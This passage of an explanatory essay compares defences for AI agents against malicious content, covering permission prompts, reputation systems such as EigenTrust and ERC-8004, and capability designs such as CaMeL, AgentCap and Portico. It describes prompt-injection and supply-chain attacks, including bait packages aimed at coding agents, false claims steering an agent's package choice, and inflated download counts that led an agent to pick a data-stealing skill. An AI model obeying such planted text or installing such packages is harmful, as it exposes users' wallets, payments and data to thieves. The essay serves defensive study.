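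In February 2026 Claude Opus co-authored a change that added one of the bait packages to a cryptocurrency trading program, which gave the attackers a way into users' wallets. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages over seven months. Pezo infers from the documentation that the attackers were probably writing for coding agents, and found two cases in which an agent had used the bait. Two cases are too few to show how often the method works. But attackers can test their documentation on a model and revise it until the model picks their package, all before publishing it, which they cannot do with a human victim. Text that works on one person's agent may also work on everyone else's copy of the same model.

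### Fewer, better-timed questions

Supporters of individual control can reply that these failures come from asking users too often and at the wrong moment. When Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox with no network access by default, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The classifier can also handle routine approvals, but it missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated data leaks in the tests that BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarizes.

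Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject about 3% of individual prompts, but Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different approach, not that she saw a danger, but they suggest that she read the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were also less likely to approve several risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. And 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

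Asking users less often is not enough, though. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much effect. In Yan's study, people who answered 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who answered 18. The browser studies suggest that prompts also need to appear mainly when the right answer is "no."

The best time to ask the clerk is just before the payment, and a comparison is the most useful thing to show her. The payment software could tell her that the new account number came from an email that morning, while the last 14 payments to this supplier went to a different account. That would give her a reason to stop and call the supplier at the number she already has. The comparison should come from the company's payment records, because an agent misled by the false message might describe the new account as the supplier's usual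 one.

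## The case for reputation systems

The clerk's payment software can check a new account number against her company's last 14 payments to a supplier, but a new supplier has no payment history with her company. Other firms may have paid that supplier for years, and thousands of clerks may already have used the invoice reader she is considering. A reputation system would give her agent access to their experience.

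### What other users know

An open market for tools grows faster than anyone can review it. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 AI-agent identities registered by October 2026 in markets that run on blockchains, which are ledgers shared across many computers with no single operator. An administrator who spent five minutes on each identity would need about 22 working years to review them all once. Ratings can keep up with the market when an administrator's list can't, because users produce them as they work.

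Users also find faults that an inspection misses. Suppose the invoice reader gets one total in 500 wrong. An administrator who tries it on 50 invoices has less than a 10% chance of seeing an error, but 200 clerks who each process 100 invoices a month will run into about 40. If the tool is a remote service, the administrator usually can't read its code, so its past behavior is most of the evidence an outsider has.

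The online auction site eBay made this kind of system familiar. Buyers and sellers rated each other after every sale, and a trader's reputation was the sum of the ratings from the last six months. But a sum counts a liar's rating as much as anyone else's, so a better system needs a way to identify honest raters.

### How EigenTrust weighs the raters

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses this problem in file-sharing networks, where users' computers (peers) download files directly from one another and some peers supply fakes. The paper assumes that a peer that supplies good files probably also rates others honestly, so its opinions should count for more.

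Each peer i starts by subtracting its bad dealings with peer j from its good ones, which gives sᵢⱼ. It then replaces any negative result with zero and scales the rest so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

The scaling prevents a liar from giving a friend an arbitrarily high score. It also loses some information, because a stranger and a known cheat both get zero.

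Next, the peer asks the peers it trusts whom they trust, and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it:

tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ cⱼₖ

The peer then asks the friends of its friends, and so on. After enough rounds, all peers normally arrive at the same list of scores, which is the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values. If someone moved from peer to peer, following a recommendation at random each time, a peer's score would be the share of time they spent there.

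Peers that recommend only each other would trap the wanderer. EigenTrust therefore relies on a few pre-trusted peers, and in every round it sends a fixed fraction α of all trust back to them:

t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) Cᵀ t⁽ᵏ⁾ + α p

Here t is the list of scores, C is the table of the values cᵢⱼ, and p lists each pre-trusted peer's share of the returned trust.

A small example shows how much depends on pre-trusted raters. Three honest invoice services, A, B and C, use one another's work and split their trust equally among themselves. Two others, X and Y, have served nobody and praise only each other. Without pre-trusted raters, all five start with 20% of the trust and stay there, so X and Y look as good as the honest services. Suppose X then does a few good jobs for C, and C moves a fifth of its trust to X. C now passes trust to X in every round, and X and Y pass none back. After ten rounds X and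 Y hold 71% of all trust, and eventually they hold all of it.

If A is pre-trusted and α is 0.2, the result is very different:

| C's trust in X | Combined score of X and Y without pre-trusted raters | Combined score with A pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| One fifth | Rises toward 100% | 19% |

In the last case A scores 36%, B 22% and C 23%. The combined score S of X and Y settles where the trust they keep and the trust they receive from C balance the trust they lose:

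S = 0.8 × (S + 0.2 × 0.23), which gives S ≈ 0.19

The equation does not include the number of identities, so if X and Y invented 10,000 endorsers, they would only divide the same 19% among more names.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations. When 40% of peers were malicious and colluded, about 87% of downloads were fakes without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers' mistakes accounted for most of that 10%. Attackers did better by behaving well half the time, which raised the share of fakes to 28%.

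Attackers could also divide the work. Some peers, which Kamvar and colleagues call spies, supplied only good files and gave all their trust to accomplices that supplied only fakes. With this method, the attackers had to supply about 400 good files to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good files and fakes. The PromptMink attackers used their bait packages on npm in much the same way.

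EigenTrust does not deal with rare but serious harm, such as a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 downloads. An invoice reader that copied 99 account numbers correctly and changed the hundredth would earn an excellent score, because the formula counts transactions without considering how much money each one put at risk.

The method also requires someone to choose a set of pre-trusted peers for everyone. Kamvar and colleagues call these peers essential and suggest using very few, such as the network's designers, because a pre-trusted peer that joined the colluders would undermine the scores. They leave open how best to choose them. A registry that used EigenTrust could collect ratings from anyone, but whoever picked the pre-trusted raters would be a central authority with considerable influence over the results.

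### Why false identities are hard to exclude

In a Sybil attack, an attacker creates many false identities to gain influence over a system that counts identities. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system without a central authority cannot prevent such attacks except under conditions that no large network is likely to meet.

The proof concerns how strangers on a network could show that they are separate parties. The only direct way is to do something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles at the same time or storing a great deal of data. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as 1,000 participants. If the system tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse one computer to create any number of identities.

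Existing members could vouch for new ones, as users of the encryption program PGP do for one another's keys. But if a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q colluding members can admit an unlimited number of false ones. Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many, can be ruled out only if all participants have nearly equal resources, the whole network tests everyone at once, and each newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants.

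Many systems that seem to have no authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organization that allocates those addresses. Kamvar and colleagues proposed requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that computers can't solve before they get an identity. That would not suit a market where many legitimate raters are AI agents.

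### Limiting trust by flow

Another approach is to accept that false identities will exist and limit how many can gain trust. Members of Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that opened in 1999, certified one another, and trust flowed along the certificates from a few seed accounts. Each account could pass on only a limited amount of trust, and each accepted member used up one unit. The number of fake accounts accepted therefore depended on how much trust honest members passed to the attackers, however many accounts the attackers had created.

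AgentValve applies the idea to payments between agents. Each link in its network has a capacity, which is the amount that one agent is prepared to risk on another. A payment can go ahead only if the links between payer and payee have enough spare capacity for the full amount. Suppose the only links from honest agents to a gang of thieves are two links of $10 each. The gang can create thousands of identities and claim links of $1,000 among them, but at any moment honest agents can have at most $20 at risk:

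honest agents' exposure ≤ total capacity of links from honest to dishonest agents

A payment reserves capacity along its route until the payer rates the service. A good rating frees that capacity and adds a direct link from the payer to the provider, with capacity equal to the payment. A bad rating destroys the reserved capacity. A new provider can get its first link by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so false identities can't get a first link for free.

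Zhang and colleagues tested the design with up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk stayed the same, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two policies that simply added up good ratings. Processing a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

However, the network cannot carry many honest payments until it has enough links. Zhang and colleagues built one from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. They found no usable route for 44% of the payments they tried, and only half went through even under their most generous settings. On denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through, provided each could use several routes. For now, a clerk whose agent could pay only half of her suppliers would probably go back to paying them through the bank's website.

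The limit also applies to losses at any one moment, not over time. If the payer gives no rating before a deadline, AgentValve frees the capacity, and the thieves can use it again. A supplier might take a month to complain that its money never arrived, and by then other firms could have paid the false account too. Like EigenTrust, the design also assumes that the accounts from which trust starts are honest.

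### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or rate someone else's. The standard's designers hoped that agents from different organizations could use these public records to judge one another without an intermediary.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. The three chains held more than 150,000 feedback records between them, most of which came from reviewers whom the study flagged as Sybils:

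| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by grouping reviewers whose first funds they could trace to the same source, including when the funds had moved between blockchains. A new wallet (an account on a blockchain) needs some cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, and the public ledger shows who sent it.

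A shared source of funds is evidence of Sybils but not proof, because many unrelated people get their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded automated contracts as a source of funds but mention no similar step for exchanges, so their method may have flagged some independent reviewers. The method would also miss an attacker who funded every wallet separately. Nobody has a list of confirmed Sybils to check the result against.

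The reviewers' behavior is more convincing evidence in the largest groups, where it looks automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction.

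The operators' motives are less clear. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect from paid praise, but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, 98.5% of the rated agents with no registration file had ratings from flagged reviewers, which seems an unlikely way to promote a business. Some operators may have been testing software or trying to make the market look busy.

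Whatever the motive, faking a reputation is very cheap. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the highest possible rating is 100, and an attacker wants to raise the average to τ. The number of perfect ratings he needs is:

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

Raising the average of an agent with ten ratings from 80 to 90 takes ten more perfect ratings, which would cost under three cents in total on Base. The typical rated agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

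ERC-8004 lets reviewers enter almost any number as a rating, and some used the field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

ERC-8004's designers warned against using unfiltered averages and expected other developers to build scoring systems on top of the raw records, so the study does not show that a carefully designed score would fail. But even a good score needs honest ratings, and most rated agents on the two larger chains may have none.

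### ClawHub and the download count

Most registries use simpler signals than ERC-8004. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Anyone can publish skills there, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for tasks such as managing a calendar. ClawHub ranked skills in its search results partly by number of downloads.

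Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains how the security firm's researchers got a skill to the top of that ranking in March 2026. ClawHub normally limited how fast anyone could download skills and counted only one download per user per hour. But its developers had accidentally left public a function that added to the counter without these checks. The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with hidden code that reported each user's name and network domain. They then requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes the skill was first in its category.

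Real users then ran the skill about 3,900 times over six days in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Some users probably ran it more than once, so a real attack would have had fewer than 3,900 victims. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and cited the high score as the reason. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

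The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that, in a separate test, he had used a similar flaw to push the download count for his own skill above 4,000. Attackers may not need a flaw. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a test on npm in which a package gained about 136 downloads each time the researchers published a new version, although they changed only the version number. At that rate, 30 such updates would bring about 4,000 downloads. Some of the downloads in the test probably came from security scanners that fetch new packages to inspect them.

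A registry can scan what people publish instead of relying on popularity, but scanners also miss malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that on May 17, 2026, one account published two malicious skills for users of the trading site TradingView. The registry, ClawHub, labeled one "Pass" and the other "Review."

The attackers behind another malicious skill, omnicogg, padded its documentation to about 22 megabytes to break automated scanners. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that scanners rated the skill benign or medium risk, and that it was downloaded more than 5,000 times in under three weeks. Download counts are easy to inflate, so there may have been fewer than 5,000 victims. But a scanner's "Pass" label is a kind of reputation, and it may make users who rely on it less careful.

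### Making ratings harder to fake

Supporters of reputation systems can reply that ERC-8004 and ClawHub did very little to check who was rating what. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 92.6% of the ratings that included such a proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

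Checking the payments would help, although a seller can always pay himself through a second account. If a payment platform takes a 5% fee, an attacker who passes $10 back and forth 100 times to earn 100 ratings loses $50, whereas 100 ratings on Base now cost him 27 cents. That might deter someone who sells a cheap service, but it would not deter a thief who hopes to divert a $5,000 invoice. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it, for example by requiring reviewers to put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.

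The payment records can also be hard to interpret. On Base, 668 of 669 ratings that referred to a payment of the usual kind pointed to the same escrow account. That account held money for many agents, so the payment alone did not show which agent had done the work.

A registry can also use a formula that gives each rater less power, such as the median. It is much harder to distort than the average, because an attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control it. But agents on Ethereum had an average of only two ratings each, so three false ones, costing about 17 cents in total, would often be enough. Limiting each reviewer to one rating per agent would have stopped the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times. The limit would do little against someone who used a different wallet for each rating, unless the registry also weighted reviewers by their own reputations. Like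 EigenTrust, that method needs a few raters whom somebody has chosen to trust.

Another option is to restrict who may rate whom. ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues propose extending the ban to every wallet funded from the same source as the owner's, and limiting the total influence of wallets that share a funder. If the funder were a large exchange, however, thousands of honest customers would share one limit, and each would have almost no influence.

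Sellers can also influence an agent's choice by what they write about their rivals. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, gave agents pairs of competing software packages in which one package's description made a false claim about the other package, for example that its developers had stopped work on it. In one pair, the honest package had 69 times as many weekly downloads and a more recent update, but the agent chose its rival because of the false claim. A good reputation did not protect the honest package, because the agent was free to disregard it.

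Telling the agent who had written each description didn't stop the attack, which still worked in all 72 test cases. The agent repeated the attribution but relied on the claim anyway. Louck and colleagues therefore gave the decision to a separate check, which compares the publisher of each claim with the owner of the package it describes. The check flags claims about other people's packages, without having to establish whether they are true. It caught 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of the 348 honest choices. On 13 other agents, deleting the flagged sentences cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. The check can't stop a publisher from lying about its own package, and it works only if the registry has reliable records of who owns each package.

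Reputation is most useful to the clerk where many users can see the result and a single mistake does little harm. A currency-rate service is a good example, since any agent can compare its rates with those of other services and report a wrong one the same day. Users can also rate how accurately the invoice reader reads totals, but few would ever notice if it copied their invoices to a stranger.

For the false bank account, the most useful record would be a pool of past payments from many firms. If 300 other companies had paid this supplier at its old account and none at the new one, the payment software could stop the transfer, whether the message came from a lookalike address or the supplier's hijacked mailbox. A thief would find such a history hard to fake if the pool accepted records only from companies whose identities a bank had checked. But the companies would have to disclose whom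 they pay, which many would be reluctant to do. And a supplier that really had changed banks would look just as suspicious for the first few weeks, so the clerk would still have to call.

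## The case for capability-based designs

A shared pool of payment records could show the clerk that an account number is suspicious, but only if hundreds of companies contributed to it. A capability-based design can work without that information. The agent may read the message with the false bank account and even accept it as true, but it cannot pay that account. Supporters of these designs doubt that anyone can reliably separate honest sources from dishonest ones, so they limit what any source's content can cause the agent to do.

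### The confused deputy

The idea comes from operating systems. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a computer that many people would share. Each computation had its own list of capabilities, such as permission to read a certain block of memory but not change it.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident that convinced him a capability-based design was necessary. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run). Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When one user named the billing file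 to receive debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

The operating system had checked only that the compiler was allowed to write to the directory. Hardy considered having the compiler check the names users gave it, but the directory held other sensitive files too, and some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors." In Hardy's view, the underlying problem was that the compiler had permissions from two parties, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. He called the compiler a confused deputy, the term David C later applied to language models.

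With capabilities, the compiler would have had a token for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. She could not have supplied one for the billing file because she didn't have one, and the file's name alone would not have given access to it.

Like the compiler, an agent that can pay any account number it is given can be made to use the clerk's permission to pay a number from a stranger's email. If the payment service instead issued a separate capability for each known supplier's account, the agent would pay by presenting one of them and could not use an account number from an email.

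Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call a permission "ambient" if a program can use it without selecting it. They compare this to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Capabilities are more like keys. A program that has to select a particular key can keep track of what each one is for, although a program that tries every key on the ring can still use one meant for something else. They also argue against the common belief that capabilities are just another way of writing an access list. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that the two are fundamentally different in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

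### Passing permissions on and taking them back

In the systems that Miller and colleagues favor, one program can pass a capability to another only if it has that capability and can already reach the other program. A program that starts without any connection to the outside therefore can't acquire one by itself. The clerk's agent could give the invoice reader a single invoice and no network access, so a malicious reader would have nowhere to send the invoice. This works only if the reader runs on a machine the company controls, not as a remote service.

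Miller and colleagues also reject the belief that capabilities can't be revoked. If Alice wants to let Bob use a resource for a while, she can give him a capability to a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on to the resource, and keep the ability to switch the forwarder off. When she does, Bob's capability stops working, and so does every copy he has passed to others, without Alice having to find them. A company could use a forwarder to end an agent's access to the payment service, along with the access of any helper agents the agent had started.

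### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Once Hardy's compiler could distinguish between its two capabilities, it would have used the right one, because its programmers had fixed what each was for. A language model chooses its actions based on the text it reads, so a persuasive email might lead it to use a valid capability for the wrong purpose. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning," keeps such emails away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented this Google DeepMind system, which builds on a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

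Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an amount.
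3. The interpreter labels each value with the sources it came from and the parties who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but Hardy used the term for something that lets a program act on a resource. A CaMeL label stays with a piece of data and helps determine where that data may go.

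### The false bank account under CaMeL

Suppose the clerk asks for the month's invoices to be paid, and the privileged model writes this plan:

```
for message in search_mail("invoice"):
    details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", message)
    pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

If a message told the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, nothing would happen, because the quarantined model has no tools and the plan has no forwarding step. But the thief's message contains only a false account number. The quarantined model would return that number, and the interpreter would follow the plan and pay the thief. Separating the two models is therefore not enough, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also points out, because it protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data they use.

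The labels can stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give this example of a rule:

call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)

The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is "tainted," meaning that it came from an untrusted source or was calculated using data from one. The false account number came from an email, so the rule blocks that payment. But every genuine invoice also arrives by email, so the rule would block all the other payments too.

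A better plan would start with the company's own supplier records, taking each supplier's account number from them and then searching the mailbox for an invoice. The thief's number would never reach the payment service, even if he had sent it from the supplier's real mailbox. If the plan instead took a supplier's name from an email and then looked up the account, the email would have influenced who gets paid, and a strict system would label the account as tainted. The amounts still come from emails, so the company would need a looser rule for them, such as accepting any amount that matches a purchase order.

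CaMeLoT, an extension built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before the interpreter runs any of it. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which revises the plan. CaMeLoT would reject the three-line plan above before the agent opened any email. It can also enforce rules about a whole job, such as that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed, whereas CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time. But CaMeLoT's map simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

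### CaMeL's results and weaknesses

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated bank, travel, Slack and office accounts while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defenses: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. The drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest.

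The drop in completed tasks can be much larger when money is involved. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Payments are probably hard because a bill is untrusted but is often the only document that states whom to pay and how much. *ToolFence* (2026) also reran CaMeL and found it significantly slower than defenses that only filter or reword the prompt.

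Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, if a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL adds the "secret" label only when the change happens, so the unchanged value doesn't get that label. An attacker can also learn a little from whether CaMeL blocks an attempt. CaMeL retries failed plans without tracking what the failures reveal, so the attacker could repeat this until they had the whole secret.

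To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that labels every value at every step. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret data can affect public results only through whether the program finishes. The agent they built with it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So at least some of the loss in task completion that they measured in CaMeL comes from its particular design.

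*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) used computer-checked proofs to compare two-model designs with and without labels. In its example without labels, the quarantined model could copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sent. With labels, the notes stayed private whatever the quarantined model did, as long as the attacker couldn't see the details of refused requests. An attacker who saw those details might learn about the notes from what the agent had tried to send, but seeing only the name of the refused tool was harmless. A company that uses such a design therefore has to limit what its error messages reveal.

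Untrusted text can also influence a plan that contains a choice. If the clerk asks the agent to pay urgent invoices today and the rest on Friday, anyone who writes "urgent" on an invoice gets paid today.

### Limiting the agent to certain websites

CaMeL has influenced a widely used product, Google's Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Chrome limits the websites its agent can use during a task. The design, Agent Origin Sets, keeps two lists of origins (an origin is roughly a website's address). The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones.

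The model that plans the agent's work proposes new origins, and a separate gating function checks whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never receives untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. The browser doesn't give the agent content from any origin that isn't on a list, even an advertisement embedded in a permitted page. Data from the permitted sites can go only to the writable ones. Chrome also allows the model to generate only web addresses that are known and public, because an attacker could otherwise have the agent hide private information in an address.

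In the clerk's case, the supplier's website and the currency service could be read-only, while her webmail and the bank's payment page would have to be writable. An injected instruction on the supplier's website could not make the agent open her personnel file or upload invoices to a stranger's website. It might still make the agent email the invoices to a stranger, since the agent may use her webmail.

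Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set and had no separate list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. Parker explained that the right balance was hard to find before Google had seen how the limits affected people's tasks. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (August 2026) wrote that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task," but did not mention two separate sets.

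Under this design, Google's software chooses the sites for each task, so neither an administrator nor the user has to. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a model checks whether the site is relevant. That saves the clerk a lot of work, but the model could be wrong. The lists also can't stop the agent from entering the false bank account, because the payment page is relevant whichever account the agent types into it. According to Berschadski, Chrome's agent stops before it submits a financial transaction and asks the user to approve it, so the clerk would again have to notice the new number.

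### A token for each action

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities to single actions instead of whole websites. Its system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its MCP servers. Before each tool call, the agent has to request a token and state its purpose. If the policy allows the call, AgentCap issues a signed token that names the agent, the action, the resource, the purpose and the session. A gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. In the sample banking policy, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and permits one payment. The agent can't get that token until it has permission to check the balance.

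An agent can pass a weaker version of its token to a helper. If the original token has action a, resource r, a budget of b calls, expiry time e and d remaining delegations, the helper's token must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The helper therefore can't do anything the first agent couldn't, and the chain of helpers has to end.

The policy can also protect particular arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap records which source supplied each value and rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content. It would refuse the thief's account number but accept a number that also appeared in the clerk's request or in a record the policy treats as trusted.

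AgentCap includes a small reputation system that scores the agent instead of its sources. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal action, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third it is cut off.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from a second benchmark, InjecAgent:

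| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

With no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Its checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

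These are good results, but the conditions were favorable. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a company has to write its policy before it knows what employees will ask for. They ran each test once and did not try attackers who adapt to the defense. Some successful attacks on GPT-4o used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a field that it didn't label. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which AgentCap does not check. GPT-5.4's score of zero is therefore probably partly due to the model's own resistance.

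### Permissions that end during a task

A payment token that expires after 30 seconds suits a single action. Other permissions need to last for one stage of a job, but many agents keep them until the whole job is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces Portico, a system that withdraws these permissions from programming agents sooner. In one example, an agent that has to add a time limit to a program starts with access to one source file and its test. It then asks for a second file, receives a temporary capability for it, and loses that capability when the tests pass.

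In Portico, a written contract sets out in advance what the agent may ask for and which event ends each permission. The agent can't extend a permission by claiming it still needs a file, because Portico relies only on events that trusted software reports, such as the result of a test that Portico ran itself.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, the comparison system allowed it every time and Portico never did. In six further cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter the project's version history or send data over the network. The comparison system allowed all six actions, and Portico blocked them. These tests confirm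 that revocation works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

Portico also performed better than a fixed allow-list in 17 scenarios that put forbidden resources within the agent's reach. Agents with the allow-list broke the contract in 82% of runs, and agents with Portico never did. The same contract set Portico's limits and defined what counted as a violation, so this result mainly shows that Portico enforced its own rules.

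The extra control made agents less useful. On a set of programming tasks, many of which needed additional files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 with the fixed allow-list. When they could not request additional permissions, they completed only 21%. In another test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it.

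The clerk's agent could lose access to the mailbox once it had collected the invoices. Emails that arrived later could not then affect the payments, whether they came from a thief or from a supplier making a genuine correction.

### When a permission is too broad

A company can limit an agent to certain tools and still leave it too much freedom in how it uses them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checked whether the user or company had authorized the specific values the agent passed to a tool.

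In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, a merchant's agent has a tool that changes the bank account that receives the merchant's earnings. A compromised model calls the tool with an attacker's account number. The tool is permitted and the number is in the right format, so LangChain carries out the change (on a simulated payment system). The "capability gates" in the title are lists of available tools, which are much coarser than Hardy's capabilities. An entry on an MCP allow-list is similarly coarse, since in effect it grants the agent every capability the server offers.

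Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks every call against rules that the model can't change. It verifies that the tool is listed, that values such as account numbers are on an approved list, and that the amount is within a limit. It can also require a one-time key, so an agent can't repeat a payment. ScopeGate rejected the attacker's account because only the merchant's real account was on the list.

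ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorized calls by an attacking model that was told why each call was refused. In another test, it allowed all ten harmless calls. These are small tests by ScopeGate's own developer, but they did uncover a mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because that special value never counts as above a limit.

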